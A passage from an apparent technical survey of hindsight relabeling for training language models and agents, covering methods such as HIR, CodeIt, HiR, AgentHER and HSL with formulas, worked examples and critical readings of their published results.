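The supervised term makes each answer more likely under its relabeled prompt. The entropy term keeps the model's answers varied so that the next sampling phase still explores. The contrastive term discourages the model from giving the same answer whatever the prompt. For answer oᵢ, with question qᵢ and instruction pᵢ, it is:

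contrastive = −log [ P(oᵢ | qᵢ, pᵢ) ÷ sum, over all prompts k in the batch, of P(oᵢ | qₖ, pₖ) ]

Suppose a batch has three prompts. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.6 under its own prompt and 0.2 under each of the others, the fraction is 0.6 and the loss is 0.51. If the answer is equally likely under all three, the fraction is one third and the loss rises to 1.10. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.001. They also cut some answers partway through and train the model on the remainder, with an instruction that fits it.

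They tested HIR on twelve tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of difficult tests for language models. Three tasks require tracking objects as people swap them, and three require working out the order of objects from clues. The rest cover dates, counting, geometric shapes, a table of penguins, coloured objects and alphabetical sorting. The base model was FLAN-T5-large, an openly available model already trained to follow instructions.

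The baselines were PPO and Final-Answer RL. PPO used a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Final-Answer RL imitates only the right answers, much like STaR without rationalization. Zhang and colleagues also report ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers for reference. The averages below are unweighted means of the twelve published scores.

| Task | Before training | PPO | Final-Answer RL | HIR | Fine-tuning |
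|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking 5 objects | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 61.2 | 17.0 |
| Tracking 7 objects | 6.6 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 42.6 | 13.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 9.7 | 11.0 | 66.7 | 90.3 | 90.0 |
| Counting objects | 31.0 | 33.0 | 56.7 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Sorting words | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 24.7 |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 26.8 | 34.7 | 56.2 | 67.7 | 64.1 |

HIR's average is about 11 points above Final-Answer RL and 33 above PPO. The paper's introduction lists these margins against the wrong baselines. The comparison with Final-Answer RL is more informative, because Final-Answer RL used the same code and settings as HIR and differed only in discarding the failures.

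More than half of HIR's lead over Final-Answer RL comes from tracking five and seven objects, where the scores are hard to interpret. Random guessing would get 20% and 14%, and no other method clearly beat that, including fine-tuning on the right answers. A smaller version of the base model trained with HIR scored 68.3% with seven objects but only 36.8% with five, although seven should be harder. Such erratic results suggest that repeating the experiment could give quite different scores. HIR was also sensitive to its settings. Without label smoothing, which keeps a model from assigning too much probability to its training examples, it scored 23.3% on ordering three objects, below the untrained model's 33.3%.

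Zhang and colleagues class HIR as a "reward-free" method because it trains no reward model. But its script compares each output with the right answer, so it needs an answer to every training question, and the comparison yields the same one bit of information as PPO's reward. HIR therefore needs the same dataset as fine-tuning but uses less of the information in it. On word sorting, where a failed attempt reveals almost nothing about the right order, HIR did no better than Final-Answer RL and far worse than fine-tuning.

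Human ratings can replace the answer key when no single answer is right. *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) puts two rated answers to the same question in one training text, for instance with "Bad" before the worse one and "Good" before the better one. The model learns to write the better answer with the worse one in its context, and users later prompt it with "Good" alone. Liu and colleagues call HIR a special case of their method with a chain of length one. In their human evaluation of summaries, they compared Chain of Hindsight with a model trained with a single label per answer. Raters preferred Chain of Hindsight in 42.3% of comparisons and the single-label model in 29.6%, and the rest were ties. The ratings used in training show which answer people preferred, but not what task the worse answer would have satisfied.

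### Running the program to get the label

When the output is a computer program, running it shows exactly which task it does. *CodeIt* (Butt, Manczak and colleagues, 2024) used this to train a model on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their output grids, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to a new input. The 220-million-parameter model writes a program in a small language for manipulating grids, and an interpreter runs it.

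Suppose a puzzle mirrors each grid from left to right, but the model's program flips it from top to bottom:

| Input | Target output | Output of the model's program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 / 3 4 | 2 1 / 4 3 | 3 4 / 1 2 |

When a program fails a puzzle, CodeIt stores it with the same input and the output it actually produced, which makes it a correct solution to a different puzzle. CodeIt then trains the model to write this program when given the input and output grids. Because the interpreter produced the new output, the label is exact, as it was for the bit strings in HER. CodeIt discards only programs that have syntax errors or take too long to run.

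In each round, the model writes up to 24 programs for each of 400 evaluation puzzles, using only the example grids, not the answers to the test grids. It then trains on 90,000 examples drawn from the stored programs and 10,000 from a starter set. The starter set contains human-written solutions to 400 other puzzles and random mutations of those solutions.

Relabeling can produce a useless task with a correct solution. For example, a program that returns every grid unchanged correctly solves the task of copying the grid. CodeIt therefore samples stored programs more often if they reproduce more of the original puzzle's example outputs. Butt and colleagues tested this priority rule and the relabeling after 100 rounds. The table counts the puzzles solved by any program found during training, then those solved by the model's own programs in the last round.

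| Version | Any program found | Last round only |
|---|---|---|
| Full CodeIt | 59 of 400 | 49 of 400 |
| Relabeling without priority | 58 of 400 | 38 of 400 |
| No relabeling and no priority | 42 of 400 | 24 of 400 |

CodeIt solved 59 puzzles with both relabeling and the priority rule, and 42 with neither. The second and third rows differ only in relabeling, and the gain between them is nearly as large. Without relabeling, the model trained only on programs that matched every example, and progress stopped after about 30 rounds. A search that mutated the human-written programs without using a model also solved 42 puzzles. The priority rule hardly changed the number of puzzles solved over the whole run, but it helped the model keep what it had learned, raising its score in the last round from 38 to 49.

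Butt and colleagues describe the result as an implicit curriculum like HER's, starting with short programs and moving on to more complex ones. The method relies on a hand-designed language, an interpreter and a starter set of solutions. It also benefits from using programs as outputs, because they contain only instructions for transforming a grid and so nothing that conflicts with the new puzzle. Written reasoning is harder to relabel because it often mentions the original goal, which can conflict with the new one.

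### When a wrong derivation solves another problem

In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 4, 6 and 7, each usable once, and the target is 34. The solution is 4 × 7 + 6. If the model reaches another number instead, a relabeler can make that number the target. Whether this gives a valid example depends on how the model went wrong:

| Model's working | New target | Relabeled example |
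|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24, then 24 + 7 = 31 | 31 | Valid |
| 4 × 6 = 25, then 25 + 7 = 32 | 32, the number the model states | False, because 4 × 6 + 7 is 31 |
| 4 × 6 = 25, then 25 + 7 = 32 | 31, the value of 4 × 6 + 7 | Right formula, but false working |
| 6 × 6 = 36, then 36 − 4 = 32 | 32 | Breaks the rules, because it uses 6 twice |

In the first row, the model calculated correctly but chose the wrong operations for its target. In the second, using the model's stated result as the new target turns an arithmetic mistake into a training example. Recalculating the result, as in the third row, corrects the target but leaves "4 × 6 = 25" in the text, and the model trains on every token of that text. The relabeler therefore has to check each line as well as the final formula. It must also check the conditions that the new target leaves unchanged, as the last row shows.

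The reasoning may also refer to the old target. If the model writes "this gives 31, but I need 34" and stops, changing the target to 31 produces a text in which the model reaches the goal and then says it has failed. A relabeler would have to remove or rewrite such remarks, and rewriting them makes the text less like what the model would write unaided.

Countdown allows this swap because its target can be chosen freely, but in most word problems the answer follows from the question. Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 eggs, 5 eggs break, and the model calculates 36 + 5 = 41. The arithmetic is correct, but replacing the stored answer with 41 would teach the model that breaking eggs adds to their number. A valid relabeling would have to change the story so that 5 more eggs arrive, and the new story would then need to be checked against the model's working.

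A training program can avoid these problems by keeping the new target and discarding the old working. The model attempts the new puzzle from scratch, and the verifier scores those attempts as usual. Errors in the old working never enter the training data, and if that working was valid, the new puzzle has a solution. Relabeling then supplies new tasks, much as a curriculum does.

### Deleting the constraints that failed

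Many instructions combine a task with a list of constraints, such as a word limit, a required keyword and a tone. A response that fails one constraint may satisfy all the others, so deleting the failed constraint produces an instruction that the response did follow. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025, later at ICML 2026) introduced a method based on this, called Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR). HiR comes from a different team than the similarly named HIR and works differently.

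The training set contains about 17,000 instructions with at least five constraints each and around seven on average. With that many constraints, rewards become sparse. If a model satisfied each of seven constraints 60% of the time, independently of the others, it would satisfy all seven in only 2.8% of its responses. If it generated six responses to one instruction, all six would fail about 84% of the time.

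For each instruction, HiR does the following:

1. The model writes six responses.
2. Fixed rules check the hard constraints, such as length or format, and a judge checks the soft ones, such as style. A response earns 1 if it satisfies every constraint and 0 otherwise.
3. The program selects two failed responses to replay. If fewer than two failed, it generates more.
4. For each selected response, it deletes the unmet constraints from the instruction and gives the new pair a reward of 1.
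5. The model trains on the six original pairs and the two rewritten ones.

The relabeler forms the hindsight goal by joining the task description to the remaining constraints. No language model writes the goal, so errors can come only from the verdicts in step 2.

Take an instruction to describe Lisbon to a first-time visitor, with three constraints: use fewer than 50 words, include the word "river", and write in a friendly tone. The model replies: "You'll love Lisbon! Ride the old yellow tram, try a warm custard tart and watch the sunset from a hilltop." The reply is short enough, and the judge finds it friendly, but it doesn't mention the river. HiR trains on the same reply twice:

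| Prompt | Constraints in the prompt | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Under 50 words; include "river"; friendly tone | 0 |
| Rewritten | Under 50 words; friendly tone | 1 |

The update makes the reply less likely when the prompt requires "river" and more likely when it doesn't. Since the prompts differ only in that constraint, the contrast indicates which requirement the reply failed to meet.

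Partial credit would give the reply two thirds of a point for satisfying two of the three constraints. A friendly reply that mentions the river but runs to 80 words would get the same score, although it fails a different constraint. The reward doesn't distinguish the two failures. Zhang and colleagues call this reward ambiguity and argue that it can lead a model to neglect some of the constraints.

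For each token in the rewritten pair, HiR uses the kind of importance weight that STaR and HIR leave out:

weight = P(token | rewritten instruction, text so far) ÷ P_old(token | original instruction, text so far)

P_old comes from the copy of the model that wrote the reply. If a token makes sense mainly because of a deleted constraint, it is less likely under the rewritten instruction and gets less weight. HiR also clips the weight, a standard safeguard that stops the update from raising a token's probability further once it has risen past a limit. The correction is only approximate because it works token by token instead of on the whole reply. But deleting a constraint usually changes the probability of a reply far less than hiding the answer to a mathematics problem does.

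The method selects replies by a score with two parts:

score = entropy + λ × share of constraints met

HiR measures a reply's diversity by its entropy, which adds up the model's uncertainty at every token and is high when the model had many plausible ways to continue. The weight λ starts at 2 and grows by 5% with each training step, so HiR favours diverse replies early on and replies that meet nearly all the constraints later. For example, suppose one reply has an entropy of 60 and meets one of three constraints, while another has an entropy of 50 and meets two. At the start, the first scores 60.7 and the second 51.3. The second scores higher from step 56, when λ passes 30.

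This entropy is a sum over tokens, not an average, so longer responses tend to score higher, but Zhang and colleagues report that training did not make the model's responses longer. They also found that a starting value of 2 for λ worked best across models, and that much smaller or larger values hurt performance.

Deletion has two limitations. A constraint the model never meets cannot appear in a rewritten instruction, so the model sees it only in prompts where every reply failed, and relabeled data can overrepresent instructions without the hard parts. The reward also covers only the listed constraints. Zhang and colleagues tell the judge to consider one criterion at a time and ignore the instruction's other requirements. If no criterion mentions the city, a short, friendly description of Porto could pass when the instruction asked for Lisbon.

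### Replay compared with partial credit

Zhang and colleagues tested HiR's relabeling directly against a shaped reward by training three small models on the same instructions with different rewards. The all-or-nothing version gives a point only when a response meets every constraint, and the partial-credit version gives the fraction met. Another version replays responses chosen at random instead of by HiR's score. The table shows the percentage of prompts in two benchmarks on which the trained model met every constraint.

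| Model and benchmark | Before training | All-or-nothing | Partial credit | Random replay | HiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | 71.2 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 79.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, IFBench | 23.8 | 25.3 | 26.6 | 28.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 72.6 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFBench | 26.2 | 31.1 | 31.6 | 33.7 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, IFEval | 83.4 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 86.3 |
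| Qwen3-4B, IFBench | 29.9 | 34.1 | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

HiR beat partial credit in all 21 comparisons (seven benchmarks for each of three models), by an average of 3.2 points. Although partial credit is a denser reward than the all-or-nothing reward, it scored only 0.7 points higher on average.

Relabeling accounts for about 60% of HiR's average improvement over partial credit, and its rule for choosing which replies to relabel accounts for the rest. Across all 21 comparisons, random replay, which relabels randomly chosen replies, scored an average of 1.9 points above partial credit, and the selection rule added another 1.3. Llama on IFEval was unusual, with random replay gaining only 0.8 points and the selection rule adding 3.7.

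HiR's higher scores do not appear to come from training on more data. It uses six new responses and two replays per instruction, and the settings list the same total of eight samples for all the reinforcement-learning runs. But the published scores average five evaluations of each trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Small differences, such as HiR's half-point lead on IFEval with Qwen3, may be noise.

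The partial-credit reward was also simple, with equal weight on every constraint and a fixed form throughout training. The experiment doesn't compare HiR with rewards that give more weight to rarely met constraints or add a bonus for meeting every constraint. Still, equal partial credit is an obvious reward to try first, and relabeling consistently beat it.

Some of the results are harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to judge soft constraints in training and to score responses in evaluation. If the judge tends to accept a certain style as "formal" or "engaging", a model can learn that style in training and earn credit for it again in the test. The partial-credit models trained against the same judge, so they could also learn the style, but the HiR models may have learned it more effectively.

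Three of the seven benchmarks avoid this problem because code can check their constraints. IFEval has 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction, such as word counts and required keywords. IFBench has 294 prompts with 58 new constraints, designed to test whether a model can follow kinds of instruction it hasn't seen. MulDimIF has 1,200 test samples, although some of the training data came from the same project.

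HiR's average lead over partial credit was 3.9 points on these three benchmarks and 2.7 on the other four (CFBench, InfoBench, ComplexBench and FollowBench), so a shared judge can't explain the whole improvement. But code can check only constraints like length, format and keywords. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged tone, style and content and also supplied the reward, so its scores can't show whether the models learned to write in the requested style or in a style that DeepSeek-V3.1 accepts.

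## Relabeling what an agent did as the task it was given

An agent working in a browser, a simulated home or a set of software tools may take dozens of actions in one attempt. Even when the attempt fails, some of those actions usually accomplish something. For example, an agent that books the wrong flight may still have filled in the search form correctly and found the fastest route. A relabeler can write a new task that those steps do complete.

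The relabeler must work out which actions had an effect and what they achieved together. Its label is also hard to check. Agent benchmarks often grade each task with a program written for that task, such as a script that inspects the final state of a spreadsheet. A task the relabeler has invented has no such program, so most methods rely on a judge.

### Exploring first and writing the instruction later

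Two precursors from 2024 did not start from a failed task. The agent explored, and a language model wrote an instruction to fit what it had done. *BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model as both labeler and agent. The labeler writes an instruction for a trajectory, and the agent tries to follow it, which produces a new trajectory for the labeler to describe. The first trajectories may be random clicks that no sensible instruction fits, but after a few rounds a short instruction tends to describe them well. A language model then filters out instruction-trajectory pairs that still don't match.

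*NNetNav* (2024), by some of the same researchers, deals with longer browser sessions and ends unpromising ones early. At intervals, a language model tries to describe the session so far as a meaningful subtask, and if the model can't, the program ends the session. The idea is that long tasks break down into shorter ones, so a session that has accomplished nothing recognisable is unlikely to become a useful demonstration.

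An exploring agent may do things that no user would ask for. This is less likely in failed attempts at assigned tasks, because the agent was trying to do something useful.

### A failed purchase, stage by stage

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels agents' failed trajectories. In one example, an agent compares seven suppliers but fails because it picks one just above the price limit. Ding estimates that standard training pipelines for agents discard 60 to 75% of the trajectories they collect, because they keep only the successes.

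Suppose the request was for a standing desk under $300, and the agent recommends the supplier with the lowest price it found, $312. AgentHER processes the trajectory in four stages:

1. A failure detector assigns one of six failure types: incomplete task, constraint violation, wrong result, tool error, hallucination or off-topic behaviour. The desk is a constraint violation. The detector also gives the trajectory a weight between 0 and 1, which is lower for more serious errors. AgentHER discards anything below 0.3, such as a run in which the agent invented its observations. Going $12 over the limit is a minor error, so say the weight is 0.8.
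2. An outcome extractor lists what the agent achieved and observed, which here is the price at each of the seven suppliers. It may include only facts that appear in the environment's responses.
3. The relabeler, GPT-4o mini, turns the list into a new request, such as "Compare the price of this desk at these seven suppliers and tell me which is cheapest". It also states how confident it is that the trajectory fulfils the request. A judge from another model family, Qwen2.5-72B, reads the request and the whole trajectory and gives its own confidence. Both must reach a threshold, which worked best at 0.5, and the relabeler has up to three attempts. A request for the cheapest desk on the market should fail, because the agent looked at only seven suppliers.
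4. A program packages the accepted request and the trajectory as training data.

The packaged data serve two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates the trajectory when given the new request, and the weight of 0.8 scales the loss. The other kind is direct preference optimization (DPO), which normally teaches a model to prefer one of two answers to the same prompt. AgentHER instead uses one trajectory with two prompts:

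loss = −w × log σ( β × [gain(new goal) − gain(original goal)] )

The weight w comes from the first stage. The gain for a goal is how much training has raised the log-probability of the trajectory given that goal, relative to a reference copy of the model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the trajectory becomes more likely under the new goal relative to the original. In the example, the model learns that recommending the $312 desk answers a request for a comparison better than a request for a desk under $300. HiR uses the same contrast when it trains on one reply under two instructions.

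AgentHER does not change the trajectory, so, as in Countdown, the text may still contain remarks about the original goal, such as "this is $12 over the limit".

### What AgentHER gained

Ding tested the method on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and the programming site GitLab. Ding used 612 tasks for training data and kept the other 200 for testing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Ding chose because it is weak and fails in varied ways, produced 3,000 failed and 500 successful trajectories on the training tasks. AgentHER accepted 2,144 of the failures. The data for ToolBench, in which agents call outside software services, contained 5,000 failures and 2,000 successes.

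The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed by two of the four models that Ding trained. Agent Workflow Memory, the strongest competing method, extracts reusable routines from successful trajectories.

| Training data | WebArena, GPT-4o | WebArena, Qwen2.5-7B | ToolBench, GPT-4o | ToolBench, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 8.2 | 53.2 | 44.6 |
| Failures with their original goals | 18.0 | 13.9 | 61.4 | 54.8 |
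| Successes only | 22.3 | 17.8 | 67.8 | 61.2 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 25.6 | 22.4 | 72.4 | 66.4 |
| AgentHER, one judge | 28.7 | 25.7 | 73.9 | 71.0 |
| AgentHER, two judges | 29.9 | 26.5 | 75.4 | 72.6 |

Across all four models, AgentHER with two judges beat training on successes alone by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points on WebArena and by 7.6 to 11.4 on ToolBench.

The second row of the table controls for the amount of data by using the same 3,000 WebArena failures without relabeling. It scored about 12 points below AgentHER on WebArena for every model. The control is imperfect because AgentHER also discards the worst trajectories. But a baseline that filtered by confidence without relabeling reached only 16.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, so filtering doesn't explain the gain either.

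One ablation is harder to reconcile with this. When Ding attached random prompts to the trajectories, Qwen2.5-7B completed 20.4% of the WebArena tasks, 6.1 points below full AgentHER but 2.6 points above training on successes alone. About 30% of the improvement therefore appeared even when the new goals had nothing to do with what the agent had done. Perhaps the model benefits from more examples of what browser actions look like, whatever the goal.

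The kind of failure also matters. Incomplete tasks and constraint violations gave the largest gains on WebArena (11.0 and 9.6 points), since the agent had often gathered correct information that didn't meet the request. Trajectories that ended in a tool error added only 2.0 points. These errors made up 4% of failures on WebArena but 25% on ToolBench, where outside services are unreliable.

Relabeling was cheap. Processing the 3,000 WebArena failures took 26 minutes and cost $2.98, or about a seventh of a cent per accepted pair. Ding reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B cost another $4.20, but 4.4 hours on eight GPUs at $1.05 an hour each comes to about $37, so relabeling was an even smaller share of the total.

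All of these results come from one author's experiments with models released in 2024, none of which completed more than 21% of the WebArena test tasks before training. Failures also seem to become harder to relabel as the agent improves. When Ding repeated the process with new failures from the trained Qwen2.5-7B, success rose from 26.5% to 27.9% and then to 28.2%, while the share of failures accepted fell from 71.5% to 66.0%.

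The held-out tasks also use the same websites as the training tasks, so some of the gain may come from learning those sites' menus. That can't explain all of it, since a model trained only on WebArena data scored 66.6% on ToolBench with AgentHER, compared with 57.1% with successes alone.

### How far to trust the judges

Three doctoral students in language processing rated a sample of 200 WebArena pairs without seeing the original goals. They checked whether each trajectory correctly and completely demonstrated its new goal. Of the accepted pairs, 5.9% were invalid with one judge and 2.9% with the second judge added.

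These percentages correspond to 10 invalid pairs out of 169 and 4 out of 137. If the second judge only removed pairs that the relabeler had passed, it rejected 26 valid pairs along with 6 invalid ones. Losing those valid pairs is reasonable when there are many failures to relabel. Using Qwen2.5-72B for both roles left 4.4% of pairs invalid, which suggests that two models from different families are less likely to miss the same errors than two runs of one model.

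The raters also found that about 39% of the pairs rejected by the confidence filter were valid. But removing the filter raised the share of invalid labels to 15% and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 26.5% to 22.3%, a drop equal to almost half of AgentHER's gain over training on successes alone. Web agents may therefore be less tolerant of bad labels than the grid-world agent in HIGhER.

If no proposed goal passes both judges, AgentHER can fall back on one in which the relabeler's confidence was at least 80% of the threshold. In the published algorithm, these fallback goals scored below the full threshold, so the second judge never checked them.

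The judges can also agree on a bad label, as one of Ding's examples shows. An agent had to list a user's open GitLab issues that had gone 30 days without an update. It found 11 open issues, filtered them to the 8 with recent updates, and reported "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found". But if 8 of the 11 were recent, the other 3 were the ones the user wanted. The failure analysis repeats the agent's mistake, calling the error minor on the grounds that no issue matched the request.

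The relabeler then wrote a request to list all the user's open issues with their labels and dates. Both judges accepted it, with confidences of 0.86 and 0.91, because the page the agent opened had shown 11 issues with those details. But the agent's answer mentions only 8 issues and gives no labels or dates, so this is a false accept, and a model trained on the pair learns to give an incomplete answer.

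### Crediting every goal along the way

AgentHER writes one goal for each failed trajectory. *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects every goal that an agent achieved during an attempt, whether the attempt failed or succeeded. For instance, an agent that puts two mugs in a cabinet completes the task of putting one mug there about halfway through.

Their method, Hindsight Supervised Learning (HSL), relabels new trajectories throughout training. The main test was ALFWorld, a simulated home that the agent navigates through text, with chores such as heating food or examining an object under a lamp. The agent was Llama 3.2 1B and the relabeler was the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Each training step goes as follows:

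1. The current agent attempts 18 tasks.
2. The relabeler goes through each trajectory action by action, keeping track of where the agent is and what it is holding. It records each chore that the agent completes, choosing from a list of six types.
3. For each completed chore, the program cuts the trajectory at the point of completion and pairs it with an instruction for that chore.
4. The relabeler marks every action in the shortened trajectory as relevant or irrelevant to the new instruction.
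5. The program adds the result to a buffer that keeps the 100 newest demonstrations, and the agent trains on a mixture of these and expert demonstrations.

In one example, an agent had to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. It went to the microwave, then took a mug from the coffee machine and put it on the fridge. The relabeler changed the task to putting a mug on a fridge. The trip to the microwave was unnecessary for that task, so imitating the whole trajectory would teach the agent to make the detour.

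HSL therefore masks irrelevant actions, keeping them in the text the model reads but leaving them out of the loss. The agent learns what to do after these actions without learning to take them.

HSL also chooses some demonstrations more often than others. If n of a demonstration's T actions are relevant, its sampling weight is:

weight = (n ÷ T)^α × n

The fraction n ÷ T favours direct solutions, and the final n favours tasks that take more steps, as a rough measure of difficulty. The exponent α sets how much directness matters. Li and colleagues use α = 0.8:

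| Relevant actions | All actions | Weight at α = 1 | Weight at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 10 | 8.1 | 8.3 |

At α = 1, the agent trains on the demonstration with nine relevant actions nine times as often as on the first. Without the weighting, easy chores would dominate the training data, because agents complete them by accident most often. But the number of steps is a crude measure of difficulty. A roundabout solution can have a high weight if every action contributes something, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a relevant action can be inefficient.

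They justify both techniques with a bound on how far the agent's choices differ from an expert's:

difference ≤ E + C × κ × √(H ÷ 2) + C × δ

E measures how poorly the agent fits the expert demonstrations, and H measures how poorly it fits the relabeled ones. κ is large when the relabeled data rarely include situations an expert would meet, and weighting is meant to reduce it. δ measures how far the relabeled actions depart from the expert's, and masking is meant to reduce it. The bound is very loose. C is 2(T − 1), where T is the maximum number of steps, so C is 78 for ALFWorld's limit of 40. The difference on the left can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless δ is below about 0.013. It is best read as a reason to try weighting and masking, and the evidence that they work comes from the experiments.

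### Results in homes, crafting and shopping

Li and colleagues also used PlanCraft, where an agent crafts items from the game Minecraft, and WebShop, a simulated online store. The ALFWorld and PlanCraft figures are success rates, while the WebShop figures include partial credit for how well a purchase matches the request. All the fine-tuned agents use the 1-billion-parameter model. Their ALFWorld and WebShop figures are averages of three training runs, and their PlanCraft figures come from one run.

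| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | PlanCraft | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B acting as the agent | 33.6 | 20.9 | 59.2 | 48.4 |
| Imitating expert demonstrations | 79.5 | 75.9 | 70.0 | 62.6 |
| The same, plus the agent's own successes | 69.1 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 62.8 |
| The same, plus demonstrations by the 70B model | 80.7 | 79.9 | 64.4 | 61.7 |
| The same, plus BAGEL's data | 88.1 | 87.1 | 69.2 | 63.5 |
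| The same, plus HSL | 93.6 | 96.3 | 75.1 | 66.5 |
| Imitation and DPO | 84.5 | 81.1 | 71.3 | 69.3 |
| Imitation and DPO, plus HSL | 92.9 | 95.3 | 75.4 | 70.3 |

The 70B model was a poor agent in ALFWorld but a good relabeler. Li and colleagues checked 200 of its labels by hand and found 180 correct. They argue that relabeling is easier than acting because the model can see what each action did from the observation that follows, instead of having to predict it. The comparison somewhat favours relabeling, since the relabeling prompt lists the possible chores and describes what counts as completing each one.

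HSL beats BAGEL by about nine points in new rooms, possibly because it uses fresh trajectories. In this version of BAGEL, the 70B model labels and filters one fixed set of trajectories before training, so the data don't change as the agent improves.

HSL helped least in WebShop, where it raised DPO's result by 1.0 point. Each attempt there ends with a single purchase, which leaves no other goals to collect. In ALFWorld, HSL made up for a shortage of expert data. DPO with HSL succeeded on 92.5% of tasks in new rooms using 800 expert demonstrations, while DPO alone reached 82.8% using more than 3,200.

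Li and colleagues then removed parts of the method. These are success rates in new rooms for different numbers of expert demonstrations:

| Version | 800 | 1,600 | More than 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.2 | 64.2 | 78.4 |
| Full HSL | 83.6 | 96.3 | 97.8 |
| Equal sampling weights | 80.0 | 88.1 | 93.3 |
| No masking | 58.2 | 82.1 | 90.3 |
| Only the final goal of failed attempts | 67.9 | 72.4 | 70.2 |

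With 800 demonstrations, almost all of the benefit disappeared without masking. An agent trained on so few demonstrations takes many useless actions, and training without masking teaches it to repeat them. Masking mattered less for better agents, which take fewer useless actions.

The version in the last row is the closest to earlier hindsight methods. It stops improving as the number of expert demonstrations grows, because a better agent fails less often and leaves less to relabel. It differs from HSL in two ways, ignoring successful attempts and keeping only one goal from each failure, so the table can't show which matters more. The row also helps rule out extra training alone as the explanation for HSL's gains. Both HSL and this version continue training a model that has already finished imitation training, but with the full set of demonstrations this version did worse than imitation alone.

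HSL needs expert demonstrations to keep training stable. It also needs a description of the possible goals, which an open website doesn't provide. Relabeling adds computing time, taking 62 of the roughly 98 seconds in each training step.

### Rewriting the attempt as well

An agent may come close to a goal without reaching it, such as when it walks past a star on its way to a key. HER can't use picking up the star as a hindsight goal, because the agent never did it. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECHO, which has a language model write the route the agent could have taken to the star.

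After each attempt, the model summarises what happened, lists goals it could now explain how to reach, and writes a short workflow for each. If memory already holds a workflow for a goal, the program keeps the shorter of the two. The agent reads these workflows in later attempts, and its weights never change.

The model may write a workflow that doesn't work. Hu and colleagues tested 40 workflows by giving them to the agent as instructions, and the agent reached the goal with 34 of them. Four failed because the agent didn't follow the workflow, and two because the workflow contained an impossible step. Keeping the shorter version adds another risk, since a short, wrong workflow can keep out a longer, correct one. Hu and colleagues report that this is very rare, because the model can decline to propose a goal.

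ECHO was tested with GPT-4o in ten grid worlds, each with four objects spread over four rooms. The agent received 16 requests in a row in each world, and the layout stayed the same so the agent could learn where things were. ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than that of an agent without memory and 42% higher than that of the next best method. The fixed layout suits ECHO because a route to an object remains correct for every later request.

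The advantage was smaller in a simulated workplace, where the agent had to find out which colleagues had the information to answer a question. ECHO reduced messages by an average of about 1.6 per question, but Reflexion, in which the model writes general notes on its own performance, gave more accurate answers.

*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) adds a test of the new task. BREW builds a library of written advice for an agent, again without changing the agent's weights. When an attempt fails, a language model writes a new task that fits what the agent did. The agent then attempts the new task from the beginning, and a grader scores the result. About half of these second attempts succeed.

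The second attempt produces a new trajectory for the new task instead of relying on the relabeler's claim about an old one. This removes the conflict between the old reasoning and the new goal, but it requires another full run of the agent, and the new task still needs a grader. OSWorld, one of the tests in the study, grades its computer-use tasks with scripts that inspect an application's final state, and a newly invented task has no ready-made script.

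A model then turns each graded attempt into lessons. Kirtania and colleagues argue that a failure yields advice about what to avoid, while the same behaviour in a successful attempt yields advice about what to do. The table shows success rates with and without relabeling:

| Test | No library | Library without relabeling | Library with relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, with o3 | 53.3 | 56.8 | 61.7 |
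| OSWorld, with GPT-5.2 | 63.0 | 65.8 | 68.3 |
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 56.6 | 59.1 | 62.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 44.3 | 46.8 | 48.5 |

Relabeling added between 1.7 and 4.9 points. The library came from only 20 or 30 training tasks, so on OSWorld relabeling required about ten additional attempts. The study doesn't compare these with ten more attempts at ordinary tasks, which might also have improved the library.

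### Relabeling a robot's failures during training

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) feeds relabeled trajectories into GRPO, which none of the methods above does. GRPO gets no signal when every attempt in a group fails. The paper's method, LfH, trains vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements.

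Suppose a robot makes eight attempts to put a green container in a bowl and fails every time. LfH proceeds as follows:

1. The program picks one failed attempt at random, and a vision-language model watches the video. If the robot touched nothing, the model answers "Nothing" and the program drops the relabeling for that group. Otherwise, the model writes an instruction for what the robot did, such as "put the tape in the bowl".
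2. In a separate query, the model scores all eight attempts against the new instruction. A success earns 1, a failure 0 and an unclear case 0.5.
3. The program computes GRPO's advantages from the new scores and adds the result to the ordinary update.

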